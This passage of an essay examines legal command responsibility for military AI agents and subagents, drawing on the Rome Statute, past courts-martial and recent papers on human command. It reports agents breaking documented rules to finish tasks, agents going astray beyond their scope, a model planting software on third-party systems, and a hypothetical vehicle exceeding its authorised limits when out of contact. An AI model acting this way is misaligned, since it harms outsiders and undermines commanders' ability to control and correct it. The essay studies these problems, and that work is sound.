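An army can demote, dismiss or imprison a soldier who breaks the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent may have learned a great deal of law from books but faces no consequences for its actions. The text of a threat can still influence a model, but not reliably. DeepSeek and GPT-5, for example, responded differently to a warning about their subagents' actions. Nichols therefore wants the human commander to answer for the agents.

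Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop them or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

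The United States is not a party to the treaty, and its courts have not always used the same test of knowledge. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control his troops in the Philippines, although prosecutors had not shown that he ordered their atrocities. At Medina's court martial, the judge told the jury that it could convict him only if he had actually known of the crimes. Medina denied knowing of them, and the jury acquitted him.

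| Element | Human subordinates | Subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The commander can give orders that subordinates will normally obey | A person can usually stop the software or cut off its access, but may not notice a breach in time |
| Knowledge | Reports, complaints and rumours reach the commander | Logs can record every action, though nobody may read them until the operation is over |
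| Prevention | Training, clear orders and supervision | Testing, a list of permitted systems that software enforces, and a working way to stop |
| Punishment | The commander can start disciplinary proceedings or refer the case to prosecutors | Nobody can punish the subagent, but the commander can withdraw it and report any people at fault |

The hardest problem is that command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls such agents de facto subjects of law because in practice their actions either comply with the law or violate it, but this does not mean they can be prosecuted. If an orchestrator writes an unlawful brief and a subagent carries it out, there may be no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander could be held responsible for. Under the Rome Statute,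 command responsibility also covers only grave international crimes, such as war crimes, and many intrusions do not qualify.

Much responsibility remains even when no human wrote the order. A commander who uses agents to commit a crime is responsible for his or her own act. Those who plan attacks in an armed conflict must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, whatever tools they use. A military court may punish an officer for dereliction of duty, and a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. The law is weaker on carelessness, because war crimes usually require intent and knowledge. Lawyers disagree about how far recklessness can suffice, so a commander who negligently deploys an unsafe agent may escape a war crimes conviction.

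Two civilian approaches try to address such cases. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adopts Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's view that accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. Unpredictable agents weaken both, but the paper notes that legal responsibility depends on what people could foresee and what precautions they took. By that standard, the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 make it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent without a stated scope going astray. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users of agents when the risk is common knowledge. It rejects holding the agents themselves responsible.

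Delegation also gives the responsible person more to supervise. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that one agent working at machine speed can already exceed what a person can supervise. If agents create further agents, that person's control has to reach all of them. The paper also treats whether anyone authorised each delegation as a separate question. A commander could settle this beforehand by deciding whether subagents may brief others, and how many levels deep.

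### Initiative that affects outsiders

Armies value initiative because a subordinate on the spot can take an opportunity that headquarters cannot see. But an agent that finds another route through a network may cross machines belonging to a hospital, an ally or a company in a neutral country, with nothing to identify the owner. The effects can also spread widely, as they did when the NotPetya malware moved from Ukraine to companies around the world.

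Determination can make this worse. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents three computer operations tasks in which the user's instruction could not be carried out without breaking a documented rule. Agents broke the rule more often when their software pushed them harder to finish. Developers encourage this persistence because it improves results on long tasks, and most armies would praise it in a platoon leader. The harm was reduced when a user stayed engaged. When no user was present, telling agents to document their work also reduced violations.

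These findings favour detailed command, in which the superior names the targets and permitted actions and leaves little freedom to depart from them. But armies have argued since Moltke's time that a detailed plan fails when circumstances change, and an agent cut off from its superior cannot ask for a new one.

Stopping is usually less harmful for an agent, though. A company that halts under fire on an open slope may lose many soldiers, while an agent that halts inside a network may lose some time or its access. There are exceptions, such as when an agent has half finished changing a system other people depend on, so planners have to define a safe stop in advance. Where a safe stop exists, an agent that finds its task impossible can wait, which B Company's commander did not do.

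Some freedom over method is still worthwhile, as it was for the analyst who guessed "1257" during Operation Glowing Symphony. But the choice of method can affect outsiders as much as the choice of target can, as it did when Mythos 5 planted software. A commander who lets an agent choose its methods would therefore need to rule out routes through third parties' systems.

### Three views of human command

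Writers on military AI disagree about whether a machine can be a subordinate. *Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass, holds that it can. The paper objects to the usual demand for "meaningful human control" because it assumes that a person constantly supervises the machine and can intervene, which defeats the purpose of autonomy and fails when an enemy jams communications. Instead, a human commander would delegate authority to the machine through a statement of intent, as to any subordinate, and the machine could then divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines. The paper argues that a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment, so someone can always be held responsible.

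The paper's hypothetical mission shows how much freedom this might involve. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander wants a report and a recommendation before any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. The paper presents this as disciplined initiative, and for a wounded soldier it seems right. But if an agent in a network exceeded its scope in the same way, it would be doing roughly what designers most want to prevent. The approach therefore needs to distinguish firmly between guidance that an agent may exceed when it is out of contact and limits that it may not.

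Mike Groen, a retired lieutenant general in the US Marines, takes the opposite position on authority in *Digits Collide. Commanders Decide. Command and Control in a Digitally Transformed Age*, writing that "Command authority cannot be devolved to machines." For Groen, command is the lawful authority one person holds over military subordinates, while control consists of the orders, plans and procedures through which that person exercises it. A staff can draft these without gaining the authority to command. On this view, an orchestrator's brief resembles a staff officer's draft, and it binds subagents only because it rests on a human commander's authority.

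That makes clear whose order it is, but it also makes the commander responsible for a great deal. Groen himself expects trouble when many hundreds of digital agents require human intervention. He also warns that subordinates' initiative, normally welcome, may lead to conflicting actions when everyone can see the same opportunities.

Davidovic doubts that keeping formal authority is enough. In her view, human judgement matters only if it is a real part of the explanation for an outcome. She compares a commander who relies on an agent's selection of evidence to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's selection that leaves out the accused's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's selection explains why an innocent person faces trial. She also finds human judgement during design and testing insufficient, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and draws on its memory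 can move too far from what anyone intended. She thinks people could oversee agents in real time only through other AI systems.

Her conclusion covers only some uses of agents, mainly combining intelligence and managing battles where lives are at stake. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, automatic safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She warns that insisting on a human signature can distract from those measures.

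Elise Annett and James Giordano share her distrust of last-minute approval, but their Breaking Defense article, *Synthesized Command & Control*, proposes building the commander's intent and limits into the software so that these shape every decision leading to the final one. Responsibility would then extend to the people who design and configure the system. The article does not test this model, and Davidovic's objection to judgement at the design stage applies to it.

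Davidovic's test also distinguishes between cyber operations. If officials choose twelve systems after checking who owns them, and software confines the agents to those twelve, the officials' judgement largely explains which systems the operation affects, even if an orchestrator wrote every brief. If the officials instead approve a list that an agent compiled from intelligence nobody else has read, their judgement explains much less. Groen would recognise a human commander in both cases, but Davidovic would find meaningful human judgement only in the first.
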